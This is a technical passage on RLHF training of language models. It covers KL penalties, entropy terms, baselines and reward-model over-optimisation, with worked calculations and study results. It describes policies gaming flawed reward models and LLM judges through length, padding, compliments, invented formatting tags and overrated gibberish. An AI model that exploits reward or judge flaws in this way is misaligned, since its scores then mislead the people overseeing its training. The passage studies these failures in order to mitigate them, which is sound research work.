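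Of these tests, instruction following is the closest to ordinary chat, although a program still checks the answers. Before training, the Qwen model met the instructions at least once in 64 attempts for 80% of prompts. After training on mathematics, no run in the main comparison exceeded 73%, and several of the highest-entropy runs were near 65% or lower. Developers who want to preserve variety during RLHF should therefore measure it directly, by sampling several replies to each of a fixed set of chat prompts throughout training and comparing what the replies recommend or claim.

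## Entropy terms, KL penalties and reward over-optimisation

An over-optimised policy often repeats one pattern that the reward model overrates. An entropy term may reduce this repetition, but it does not correct the reward model, and a policy that explores more widely can also find more of the reward model's errors.

### The measured shape of over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, then used PPO to train policies against the proxies, with no KL penalty in most runs.

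At first both scores rose. Then the gold score peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

with two fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^*=e^{a/b-1}$, where the gain is $b\,d^*$. The curve returns to zero at $e\,d^*$, so a policy that reaches about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence has lost everything it gained. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$ and almost the same $a$, which makes the peak later and higher. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

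Random error in the proxy would not produce this fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting for a high proxy score then also selects for high noise, so each extra proxy point brings only half a gold point on average, but the expected gold score never falls. A fall requires errors that get worse as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model trained on data where longer answers were better might keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues expect errors of this kind to explain most of the decline.

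Another example uses best-of-n sampling, which selects the response with the highest proxy score out of n. The question was what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 responses, a small proxy gave its highest score to "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100, the highest proxy score was 0.90, for a description of a tornado that the gold model scored at −0.34. Results for single questions are noisy, and the smooth curve appears only in averages over many questions.

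The same formula fits methods that learn directly from preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4-judged win rates instead of a gold score and found that the formula had half the error of a quadratic fit. Correcting for response length did not stop the decline in win rate and may have made it worse.

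Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a bound that helps explain the pattern. The gap between the average proxy reward and the average true reward is at most

$$\sqrt{1+\chi^2}\;\sqrt{L},$$

where $L$ is the reward model's mean squared error on its own training distribution, and the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far the policy has moved from that distribution.

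Suppose a reward model is exactly right except on one kind of text, which it overrates by 1 and which makes up a millionth of its training distribution. Its root-mean-square error is 0.001, so it looks excellent in tests. If the policy produces this text 1% of the time, the reward model overstates the average reward by 0.01, about 10 times the root-mean-square error. At 50%, it overstates the average by 0.5, or 500 times that error. The policy's KL divergence from the training distribution is only about 0.08 in the first case and 6.2 in the second, so the reward model's error can be greatly amplified even when the KL divergence is moderate.

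### Is a KL penalty just early stopping?

Gao and colleagues varied the coefficient of the KL penalty in one set of runs. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the coefficient. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to that point, much as stopping the run early would have done. At any given distance, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores. They warn that this result may be especially sensitive to hyperparameters.

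To use early stopping, developers need to know when quality has peaked, which they can't tell from the proxy reward. Without a gold model, they have to pay for human comparisons during training or rely on another model's evaluations. A KL penalty doesn't reliably keep the policy at the peak either, because with a small coefficient the policy can settle well beyond it.

A later experiment suggests that the KL penalty can do more than early stopping does. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained Qwen2.5 models on general instructions with a learned reward model. They applied early stopping to every run, based on the training win rate. The three-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference answers was 44.2% without the penalty and 52.8% with it. For a 1.5-billion-parameter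 model, the figures were 21.7% and 27.6%. The 2022 study used different models, data and a different algorithm, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but the equivalence between a KL penalty and early stopping is not a general rule.

### Entropy and KL terms in a dialogue model

Zheng and colleagues observed over-optimisation in their seven-billion-parameter Chinese dialogue model, whose reward model was trained on human comparisons. Under plain PPO, the reward rose and the training loss converged smoothly, but people and GPT-4 did not judge the higher-reward responses to be better. The responses grew longer and their perplexity fell. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so the fall means that the policy was assigning higher probability, on average, to the tokens it generated. It had converged on a few patterns that received unusually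 high scores.

Dividing the rewards by their running standard deviation did little to prevent the collapse. Normalising and clipping the rewards kept training stable for a while, but length and perplexity drifted in the same directions, which suggests that training would still have collapsed later. Changing PPO's clip range had little effect. Only a KL penalty or an entropy term gave lasting stability.

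A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 kept the policy's divergence from the reference model almost at zero, yet the responses still improved significantly. An earlier Anthropic project used a coefficient of 0.001 and found no significant effect, so the penalty's usefulness depends heavily on its strength.

The entropy bonus was much harder to tune than the KL penalty. It had a loss coefficient of 0.01 and needed a clipping threshold, because the optimiser would otherwise keep raising entropy as far as possible. When Zheng and colleagues added the bonus to a PPO set-up that normally converged, changing the threshold by only 10% made training fail. Even a well-tuned bonus had no clear advantage over the KL penalty, so they recommend the penalty.

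These tests are better evidence about stability than about quality, because the comparison of constraints relies on training curves for reward, length, perplexity and KL divergence, without a separate human win rate for each method. It also covers only one model size. Still, a term that can break a working run after such a small change is a poor safeguard against a flawed reward model.

### A maximum-entropy reward at three model sizes

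*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, by Çağatan and Akgün, tests the idea more directly. They replaced the KL penalty with an entropy term in the reward and trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. They used RLOO with a learned reward model, and used GPT-4o mini to compare the results with reference summaries. They divided the entropy term by response length and tried six entropy coefficients from 0.01 to 0.5. The KL runs used a coefficient of 0.05 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and remained stable at all three sizes.

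| Model size | Learning rate | Result with the maximum-entropy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $10^{-6}$ | Rapid over-optimisation |
| 1 billion | $10^{-7}$ | Stable, with better summaries than before training |
| 2.8 billion | $10^{-6}$ | Rapid over-optimisation |
| 2.8 billion | $10^{-7}$ or $5\times10^{-8}$ | Over-optimisation, no better than before training |
| 6.9 billion | $10^{-6}$ | Over-optimisation |
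| 6.9 billion | $10^{-7}$ | Stable |

The entropy term doesn't explain the successful runs, because at one billion parameters and the lower learning rate, a run with an entropy coefficient of zero did about as well. The entropy reward fell during stable runs and rose during over-optimised ones.

In the dialogue model, by contrast, perplexity fell as over-optimisation set in. The two findings are compatible because a policy without an entropy term can exploit the reward model by repeating a successful pattern, while a policy that also earns reward for unlikely text can drift into unlikely responses that the reward model overrates. Neither high nor low entropy is therefore a reliable sign that a policy is safe from over-optimisation.

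Çağatan and Akgün tested whether PPO-style updates caused the failure. The KL divergence between successive policies kept growing in the maximum-entropy runs but stayed bounded in the KL-penalised runs. Shrinking the clip range from 0.2 to as little as $10^{-4}$ did not prevent the failure in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. This control is less strict than it looks, because clipping doesn't restrain the first gradient step on a batch, but it does show that tighter clipping is no substitute for a KL penalty.

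They also reversed the sign of the entropy term, so that the policy received more reward for likely text. If adding any term to the reward caused instability, reversing the sign should have made no difference. The one-billion-parameter model now trained stably at the higher learning rate with coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1, and at 0.05 its win rate was competitive with the KL runs. At 2.8 billion parameters, no coefficient gave a stable improvement. Small coefficients stalled learning and larger ones led to over-optimisation, whereas in the smaller model large coefficients stalled learning.

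Rewarding low entropy is also unsuitable in the long term, because it makes the objective convex in the policy's probabilities, so the optimum puts all the probability on a single response. It may have helped the smaller model because, early in training, text with high probability under the policy mostly has high probability under the reference model too.

Equal coefficients do not give the entropy and KL terms equal weight, because only the entropy term is divided by response length. In a 50-token summary, an entropy coefficient of 0.05 has a fiftieth of the weight of a KL coefficient of 0.05, and even the largest entropy coefficient, 0.5, has only a fifth of that weight. Many of the maximum-entropy runs were therefore almost unregularised, and their failures may have come more from the missing KL penalty than from the entropy term. The sign-flip result on the smallest model is the best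 evidence that the entropy term itself contributed to the failures.

Each setting had one run, on one task and one model family. The middle-sized model was, strangely, the least stable, and a few more seeds might have changed that ranking. That model's collapse at all six coefficients is harder to explain by chance.

### Why entropy gives no restoring force

According to Çağatan and Akgün, the difference arises because a KL penalty, unlike an entropy reward, pulls a drifting policy back towards the reference model.

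The gradients make this more precise. Take the derivatives of the two terms with respect to the probability of a response $y$, leaving out constants that cancel because the probabilities sum to one:

$$\text{KL penalty: } -\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},\qquad \text{entropy term: } -\alpha\log\pi(y).$$

At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so the KL derivative is zero for every response and the penalty has no effect. If a response later becomes 100 times as likely as it is under the reference model, the penalty pushes its probability down with a force of $\beta \ln 100 \approx 4.6\beta$. The entropy term acts from the first step and pushes hardest towards the responses that are least likely under the reference model. It also has a restoring force, but it pulls the policy towards the uniform distribution, in which almost all text is nonsense.

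This may help explain why an entropy term could stabilise the dialogue model but not the summarisation models. Zheng and colleagues put the bonus in the loss and limited it with a threshold, so a carefully chosen setting could prevent collapse without pushing entropy up indefinitely. The summarisation runs added the term to the reward for each sampled response, with no threshold. The studies also differ in model, task, optimiser and measure of success, and neither directly compares the two placements.

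### How much gibberish each term allows

The optimal-policy formulas derived earlier show how differently the two terms handle the same flaw. Suppose the reference model produces gibberish with a total probability of one in a million. Sensible text gets a reward of 0, and the reward model mistakenly gives gibberish a 2. With a KL penalty, the odds of gibberish at the optimum are

$$\frac{P(\text{gibberish})}{P(\text{sensible})}\approx 10^{-6}\,e^{2/\beta}.$$

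At $\beta=0.2$ the odds of gibberish are 0.02, so about one response in 45 is gibberish. At $\beta=0.1$ the odds are 485, and only about one response in 490 is sensible. Gibberish and sensible responses are equally likely at $\beta=2/\ln 10^6\approx0.145$. A KL penalty can therefore protect well at one setting and hardly at all at half that setting.

With an entropy term alone, the reference probability drops out and the number of possible strings takes its place:

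$$\frac{P(\text{gibberish})}{P(\text{sensible})}=\frac{N_{\text{gibberish}}}{N_{\text{sensible}}}\,e^{2/\alpha}.$$

| Coefficient ($\alpha$ or $\beta$) | Odds of gibberish, KL penalty | Entropy term, equal numbers of strings | Entropy term, 1,000 gibberish strings per sensible one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 485 | 485 million | 485 billion |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 22,000 | 22 million |
| 1 | 0.000007 | 7.4 | 7,400 |
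| Very large | 0.000001 | 1 | 1,000 |

Raising the coefficient moves a KL-penalised policy towards the reference model, but moves an entropy-regularised policy towards a uniformly random choice among all strings. No setting of the entropy coefficient can therefore bring the odds of gibberish below the ratio of gibberish to sensible strings. That ratio is enormous, since five random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can already form about $3\times10^{23}$ strings.

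Adding an entropy bonus to a KL penalty can also undo some of the penalty's protection. Suppose $\beta$ is still 0.2, the entropy bonus is a tenth as strong, and there are $10^{20}$ gibberish strings for each sensible one, with all strings of the same kind equally likely under the reference model. The bonus then raises the odds of gibberish from 0.02 to about 2, so about two thirds of responses are gibberish.

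Some code also weakens the KL penalty by clipping the log ratio of each sampled response to reduce noise. This weakens the penalty most on the responses that have drifted furthest, and Tang and colleagues show that it creates an error that more data cannot remove. In the gibberish example, a clipping threshold of 5 would limit the penalty on any response to $0.2\times5=1$, which is less than the 2 points gibberish gains, so over 99% of responses at the optimum would be gibberish.

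Real training stops well short of these optima, and a policy can only learn from responses it samples. In 100,000 samples from the reference model, the chance of seeing any gibberish is about 10%, and an entropy term raises that chance.

### Limiting the damage or repairing the reward

A KL penalty does not correct the faulty reward. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) object that methods of this kind can suppress valuable improvements and do not specify what the policy should optimise.

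The stronger penalty that keeps gibberish rare also blocks much of the real improvement. Suppose the reference model gives a better style of answer 10% of the time, and the reward model correctly scores it 0.5 higher than the rest. Ignoring gibberish, the optimal policy uses this style 94% of the time at $\beta=0.1$ but only 58% at $\beta=0.2$. Halving the reward model's error on gibberish from 2 to 1 would keep the odds of gibberish at 0.02 at $\beta=0.1$, because those odds depend only on the error divided by $\beta$.

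The most direct fix is to collect new human comparisons on the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the gold score after $k$ rounds of this, each covering an equal share of the total distance $d$. The predicted score is $d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k)$, which moves the peak $k$ times as far out and makes it $k$ times as high. This assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that distances add up, and they expect the formula to fail when $k$ is large. New labels are also expensive, so several projects in 2026 tried to get more from a fixed reward model.

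#### Reference resets and gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues tested reference resets, which periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. In theory this should weaken the protection, because the optimum after $i$ resets is the same as under a single penalty of strength $\beta/i$. In the gibberish example, two rounds at $\beta=0.2$ would have the same nearly all-gibberish optimum as $\beta=0.1$.

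In their experiments on Reddit summaries, judged by a stronger reward model, resets raised the win rate of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1%, and the win rates of three other models changed by +7.9, +16.1 and −0.5 points. Lowering $\beta$ without resets did not give the same gain in the one-billion-parameter model.

The proposed explanation is that the policy exploits sharp peaks in the proxy reward, where similar responses get very different scores. These differences are probably errors, because similar responses should usually have similar true quality. A policy that exploits such an error tends to sit at a sharp maximum, where a small change to its weights would lose much of the reward. Between resets, once the reward had levelled off, the size of the gradient, the sharpness of the maximum and the reward model's error on the policy's own responses all fell.

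Gradient regularisation aims for flat regions directly. It subtracts a multiple of the squared gradient size from the objective:

$$J(\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2.$$

The code computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, computes the gradient again on the same responses, and uses the difference between the two gradients to estimate the extra term. In one mathematics run, this increased the time per policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so each training step took only about 1% longer.

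The table compares it with a KL penalty for three sources of reward. The first two rows show win rates on general instructions, and the rest show accuracy on school mathematics. The judge model had access to the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5.

| Source of reward | Model size | Before training | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
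| Learned reward model | 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Learned reward model | 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Language model as judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model as judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Checker | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Checker | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

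A KL penalty is more useful when the reward is easier to exploit. With a checker, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and made almost no difference to the larger one. With a language model as judge, the larger model's accuracy fell almost to zero without regularisation, and the penalty prevented this. Unregularised policies had learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags.

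Gradient regularisation did best in every row, but its theory assumes continuous actions and a smooth true reward, assumptions that fit language poorly. The method also gives no protection if the reward model is wrong over a broad, flat region. A general preference for longer answers could be such an error, since it has no sharp peak to avoid. On general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences for the reward model and judged the results, so that model's biases wouldn't show up in those win rates.

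#### Robust rewards

Wang and colleagues treat the reward model's scores as uncertain. Standard robust optimisation chooses the policy with the best result under the worst plausible set of scores. Their method instead minimises the worst plausible regret, the gap between the chosen policy's result and that of the best policy for the same scores. An ambiguity budget $\delta$ limits the total difference between the true scores and the reward model's scores for each prompt.

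Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with scores of 3, 2 and 0.

| Method | Budget $\delta$ | Response scored 3 | Response scored 2 | Response scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximisation | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Worst-case value | 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Worst-case regret | 2 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Worst-case regret | 10 | 47% | 37% | 17% |

Both robust methods spread probability out, as an entropy term does. With a small budget, however, they give low-scoring responses no probability, so bad strings can't outweigh good ones, however many there are. As the budget grows, the regret method approaches the uniform distribution, and bad strings can again outweigh good ones. Neither method excludes gibberish that the reward model overrates. They treat it as a high-scoring response and only limit how much probability it receives.

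In practice, the regret method adds a bonus to the scores of sampled responses and increases the budget as the policy drifts from its starting point. Wang and colleagues tested it on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a learned reward model as the proxy and a separate, larger reward model as the gold standard. Averaged over five seeds, its gold score peaked at 1.43. GRPO reached 1.27, PPO 1.20 and the worst-case-value method only 0.79. The regret method's proxy score at its peak was 2.53, so a large gap between proxy and gold remained.

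None of the baselines was PPO or GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty, so the results don't show that robust rewards work better than this standard safeguard. The published scores are also the highest points on each curve, as measured by the gold model. Every method can deteriorate if the policy drifts too far, so a developer without a gold model would still have to decide when to stop training.

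## How the baseline affects entropy and over-optimisation

A baseline reduces noise without changing the average update on freshly sampled responses, so it does not affect entropy or over-optimisation through that average. But real runs reuse each batch, clip the updates and take steps of finite size, and under those conditions the baseline can influence whether entropy collapses.

### A faster route to the same mistakes

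Suppose a reward model scores padded answers at 10.1 and plain ones at 10.0, although people slightly prefer the plain ones. If the policy writes each kind half the time, the average update raises the padded answer's logit by 0.025 times the learning rate. Without a baseline, the standard deviation of a single-sample estimate is about 200 times the average update, so it takes about 40,000 samples to reduce the noise to the size of that update. Even with a baseline one point above the average reward, it takes only about 400. The baseline doesn't change the average update, but it lets the policy learn the reward model's mistake from about a hundredth of the data. The policy would also learn a correct preference faster, for the same reason.

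*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) proves that adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt does not change the optimal KL-penalised policy. The constant multiplies the weight of every response by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalised. So if the optimal policy under a flawed reward model produces mostly gibberish, a better prompt-level baseline will not change that.

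Less noise may bring over-optimisation forward, but this is only a conjecture. If true quality depends only on distance from the starting policy, as in Gao and colleagues' curves, a better baseline moves the policy along the same curve in fewer steps. A run of the same length that used to end near peak quality could then end well past it. Venkatraman and colleagues provide part of the evidence, because their policies reached higher rewards with better critics. Since λ was 1, the critics could affect the policy only by reducing variance. However, those rewards came from checkers, so higher rewards meant better answers rather than over-optimisation.

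Noise could also lower the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, because random updates move the policy away from the reference model without raising its score. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) reports lower KL divergence and steadier entropy from a method with a minimum-variance baseline. But the method also makes every update on responses from the current policy, and the paper attributes both effects to that change rather than to the baseline.

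### Q-learning against PPO

An experiment from August 2025 comes closer to a test with learned reward models. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, replaced PPO's policy loss with a prediction task. Their model estimates $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after choosing token $a$ in context $s$, and builds this estimate from the policy itself:

$$Q_\theta(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}+V_\theta(s).$$

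With $\beta=0.05$, a token that is twice as likely as under the reference model has an estimated value 0.035 above $V_\theta(s)$. If the observed returns are higher than this estimate, reducing the squared prediction error raises the token's probability, the state value or both. Training on this error therefore improves the policy without a separate policy loss.

Brown and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues with several strengths of KL penalty, and plotted reward against KL divergence on held-out prompts. Q-learning and PPO had nearly the same trade-off, and the small differences looked like noise. Some similarity is unsurprising, because they also prove that an idealised form of their method is equivalent to a modified PPO.

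The reward in those plots was the reward model's own score, so two policies that exploited the same flaw in that model would look equally good. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o mini preferred the Q-learning model's responses at every penalty strength on both datasets. That test used only 32 prompts per dataset, repeated at each strength. If the preference holds up in a larger test, two policies can match in proxy reward and KL divergence and still differ in quality. The experiment changed both how the policy learns and how it estimates values, so it does not isolate the effect of the baseline.

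### When value estimates change the goal

When λ is below 1, the critic provides a baseline, and its later predictions also stand in for part of the reward. Suppose a critic overestimates the value of any reply that opens with a compliment by 0.5, while compliments have no effect on the reward model's score. With λ = 0.95 and 50 tokens to follow, this error adds about 0.46 to the advantage of the token that completes the compliment. The policy then learns to open with compliments. Unlike errors in a frozen reward model, this error should shrink as the critic trains on the returns of such replies.

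Dividing advantages by each group's standard deviation also changes the objective by reweighting prompts. Suppose that on half the prompts the responses differ in quality and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. On the other half, the responses are equally good, but the reward model's length bias gives their scores a standard deviation of 0.1. The division raises the second half's share of the total advantage magnitude from 9% to 50%. Nobody knows how common such prompts are in real RLHF data, but the division gives small, systematic scoring errors more influence.

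#### Critics and step-by-step reward models

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, and the training code adds those scores to the reward. If each plausible step adds 0.1, twenty filler steps add 2, more than the reward of 1 that a checker gives for a correct answer. Shan and colleagues argue that critics are a safer way to assign credit, because using a value estimate as a baseline does not change the objective. They call value modelling "resistant to reward hacking" in a review of related work, but do not test the claim there.

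The argument is sound at λ = 1 because filler steps cannot raise the return, whatever value the critic assigns them. At lower λ, the policy can exploit the critic's errors, as in the compliment example. A critic also does not protect against errors in the final score, because it learns to predict that score.

The difference comes more from how the code uses the step scores than from which network produces them. Suppose the code rewards each step by only the change in the process reward model's score, and sets the score after the last step to zero. These rewards then add up to minus the score of the prompt alone, which is the same for every response, so adding filler doesn't increase the total.

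### Can a critic filter a noisy reward?

*VRPO* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) claims that a better critic can correct a noisy reward. It adds an information bottleneck to the critic. The critic turns its internal state into a random vector and predicts the return from that vector alone. A penalty on the information the vector carries about the text encourages the critic to keep only what helps it predict the return.

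They also attach a frozen language-model head to the critic so that it predicts both words and returns. Two extra losses, each with a weight of 0.5, reduce the entropy of the word predictions and raise the probability of the actual text. These losses apply only where the predictions are most uncertain. They are unrelated to an entropy bonus for the policy, because the entropy they lower is that of the critic's predictions.

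In the test with a learned reward model, the policy handled multi-turn customer-service dialogues with GPT-4o, which was used to measure its performance. Final average performance was 83.8% with VRPO, 40.1% with PPO and 36.2% with GRPO. Responses grew much longer under PPO and GRPO, while VRPO's average length only rose from 94 to 95. Zhu and colleagues attribute the collapse of PPO and GRPO largely to policies exploiting the reward model's preference for length. Making the same changes to the reward model instead of the critic protected training less well.

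These results seem to conflict with the theory, because an unbiased baseline cannot remove the incentive to write long responses. One possible explanation is that λ was below 1 and VRPO's critic had learned to ignore length, so its estimates replaced part of the biased reward. VRPO would then help by biasing the gradient in a useful direction. VRPO may instead have only avoided an instability in the other two runs. Repeating the test at λ = 1 would help separate these explanations, because the critic's estimates could no longer replace any of the reward.

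The other tests used noisy labels for mathematics and science questions. The model answered each training question five times, and its most common answer became the label if at least three answers agreed. The results below are averages over seven benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | PPO | Dr. GRPO | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 22.4% | 14.4% | 20.6% | 23.7% | 25.1% |
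| Qwen3, 8 billion | 34.6% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 36.6% | 38.1% |

Dr. GRPO, which has no critic, is GRPO without the divisions by standard deviation and response length. On the weaker model, this change alone turned GRPO's eight-point loss into a small gain. VRPO's remaining lead there comes from a ten-point gain on AIME 2024, or three problems, while its gains and losses on the other six benchmarks cancel out. A special critic may help with noisy rewards, but removing the divisions is much easier to try first.

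### Equal noise, different entropy

Baselines can also affect entropy in ways that variance does not explain. Chung and colleagues took the minimum-variance baseline and moved it up or down by 0.5, which adds the same variance either way. They ran natural policy gradient 15 times with each baseline on a problem with three actions, whose rewards were 1, 0.7 and 0. With the lower baseline, the policies quickly became almost deterministic, and some settled on the action with reward 0.7. With the higher baseline, the policies kept more entropy for longer, and all 15 found the best action.

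When the baseline is low, most sampled actions have positive advantages, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever it sampled. A high baseline makes most advantages negative, which makes the sampled actions less likely. These effects cancel when averaged over all possible samples, but a training run follows only one sequence of samples, and each sample influences the next. In a two-action problem with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of runs settled on the worse action, and larger steps made this more likely.

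*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves a related result for natural policy gradient. Without a baseline, the policy can settle permanently on a worse action. With the expected reward as the baseline and suitable step sizes, it converges to the best action with probability 1. As the policy becomes nearly certain of an action, the expected reward approaches that action's own reward, so the action's advantage approaches zero and the updates that would make the policy settle on it shrink. Lower variance can't explain the result, because the variance is unbounded with or without the baseline.

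These small problems use one sample per update. Language-model training averages each update over hundreds of responses and starts from a competent policy, so individual samples should have less effect.

### Eight responses, two baselines

In *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) try to control entropy through the baseline by replacing the group mean with a quantile of the group's rewards. They usually set the quantile level $K$ to 0.4, so the baseline is the lowest reward in the group with at least 40% of the group's rewards at or below it.

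In a group of eight responses with rewards of 0 or 1, the quantile is 0 if two responses are correct, because 75% of the rewards are 0. If six are correct, the quantile is 1, because only 25% of the rewards are 0. The table gives the advantages before division by the standard deviation, which is 0.433 in both cases.

| Group | Baseline | Value | Each correct response | Each wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
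| Two correct | Mean | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Two correct | Quantile | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Six correct | Mean | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| Six correct | Quantile | 1 | 0 | −1 |

On a hard prompt, the quantile baseline gives the rare successes a positive advantage and the failures zero advantage. On an easy prompt, it gives the remaining failures a negative advantage and the successes zero advantage. Positive advantages tend to lower entropy and negative ones to raise it, so Wu and colleagues expect their method to prevent an entropy explosion on hard prompts and a collapse on easy ones.

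They offer a proof, but it leaves out part of the update. Raising one response's probability lowers all the others, and once the calculation includes this, the baseline drops out of the average. Let $g_+$ be the average log-probability gradient of correct responses and $g_-$ that of wrong ones. The average over all responses is zero, so at a success rate of 25%, $g_-=-g_+/3$. With two correct responses, the expected updates are

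$$\text{mean: } 2(0.75)\,g_+-6(0.25)\,g_-=2g_+,\qquad \text{quantile: } 2(1)\,g_+=2g_+.$$

With six correct responses and a success rate of 75%, $g_-=-3g_+$ and both baselines give $6g_+$. The quantile baseline produces the same average update from fewer responses.

Any systematic effect on entropy must therefore come from departures from this idealised update, and clipping is a likely one. The upper clipping limit applies only to positive advantages and tends to lower entropy, while the lower limit applies only to negative advantages and tends to raise it. If the baseline gives every advantage the same sign, only one of these limits can take effect after the first gradient step on a batch.

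The same reasoning applies to Jin and colleagues' checker runs, in which entropy collapsed without the negative-advantage tokens and stayed high without the positive ones. For rewards of 0 or 1, dropping the negative advantages amounts to using a baseline of 0 and reweighting the prompts. Dropping the positive ones amounts to using a baseline of 1, also with reweighted prompts. Positive advantages drive collapse in practice, but the runs made four updates per batch, so clipping probably explains part of the difference in entropy, as do the new prompt weights.

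A constant added to every advantage also moves the policy when the software that generates the text (the sampler) assigns different probabilities from the policy being trained, because the average gradient of the log-probability is then no longer zero. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) shows that the direction of the entropy change depends on whether the sampler is sharper or flatter than the policy.

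For example, suppose the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 80% and 20%, but the sampler draws them 90% and 10% of the time. Adding 1 to every advantage then raises the first token's logit by 0.1 times the learning rate and lowers the second's by the same amount, which reduces entropy. Subtracting 1 does the opposite. A quantile baseline produces such a shift because its advantages do not sum to zero. In the paper's runs, removing the shift only delayed an entropy explosion, but correcting the mismatch between the sampler and the policy prevented one for the 100 steps tested.

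Advantages that sum to zero do not keep entropy constant. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) finds that models give higher likelihood to responses with positive advantages, so entropy falls more than it rises.

### What the quantile baseline did in training

Wu and colleagues tested their baseline on mathematics problems whose answers were graded by a checker, and they used no KL penalty or entropy bonus. They added the baseline to several existing methods, including GSPO, a GRPO variant that clips whole responses instead of individual tokens. The table shows their results averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023.

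| Method | Model size | Accuracy, mean baseline | Accuracy, quantile | Pass@16, mean baseline | Pass@16, quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher upper clipping limit | 8 billion | 54.8% | 58.7% | 75.1% | 75.7% |
| Clip-Cov | 8 billion | 54.3% | 57.9% | 72.4% | 75.2% |
| KL-Cov | 8 billion | 54.8% | 55.4% | 71.3% | 75.0% |
| GSPO | 30 billion | 55.0% | 56.5% | 71.3% | 72.3% |

With the mean baseline and a higher upper clipping limit, entropy in the eight-billion-parameter model surged and accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps. With the quantile baseline, entropy stayed steady and accuracy kept rising. About 80% of responses had an advantage of zero throughout training.

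Most of the gain in the first row comes from AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 39.7% to 48.2%. That benchmark has only 30 problems, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but average accuracy improved with all four methods.

Varying $K$ gives more direct evidence that the baseline affects entropy. At $K=0.8$, the baseline is 1 whenever more than 20% of a group is correct, so most non-zero advantages are negative. Entropy climbed, responses grew longer and accuracy levelled off early. At $K=0.2$, most non-zero advantages were positive, entropy stayed low and accuracy improved little. Wu and colleagues suggest $K=0.4$ when entropy is too high and $K=0.6$ when it is too low.

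The best setting also depends on the upper clipping limit. At 0.28, most of the benefit came from ignoring failures on hard prompts, while at 0.20 it came mainly from ignoring successes on easy prompts. This fits the idea that the baseline affects entropy partly through clipping.

A learned reward model rarely gives tied scores, so a quantile baseline would leave far fewer advantages at zero. The quantile baseline also would not stop the policy from exploiting an overrated response. Suppose seven ordinary responses score 1 and the reward model mistakenly gives an eighth a score of 10. With the mean as the baseline (2.125), the ordinary responses get advantages of −1.125 and the overrated one gets +7.875. With the $K=0.4$ quantile as the baseline (1), the ordinary responses get advantages of zero, but the overrated one gets +9.
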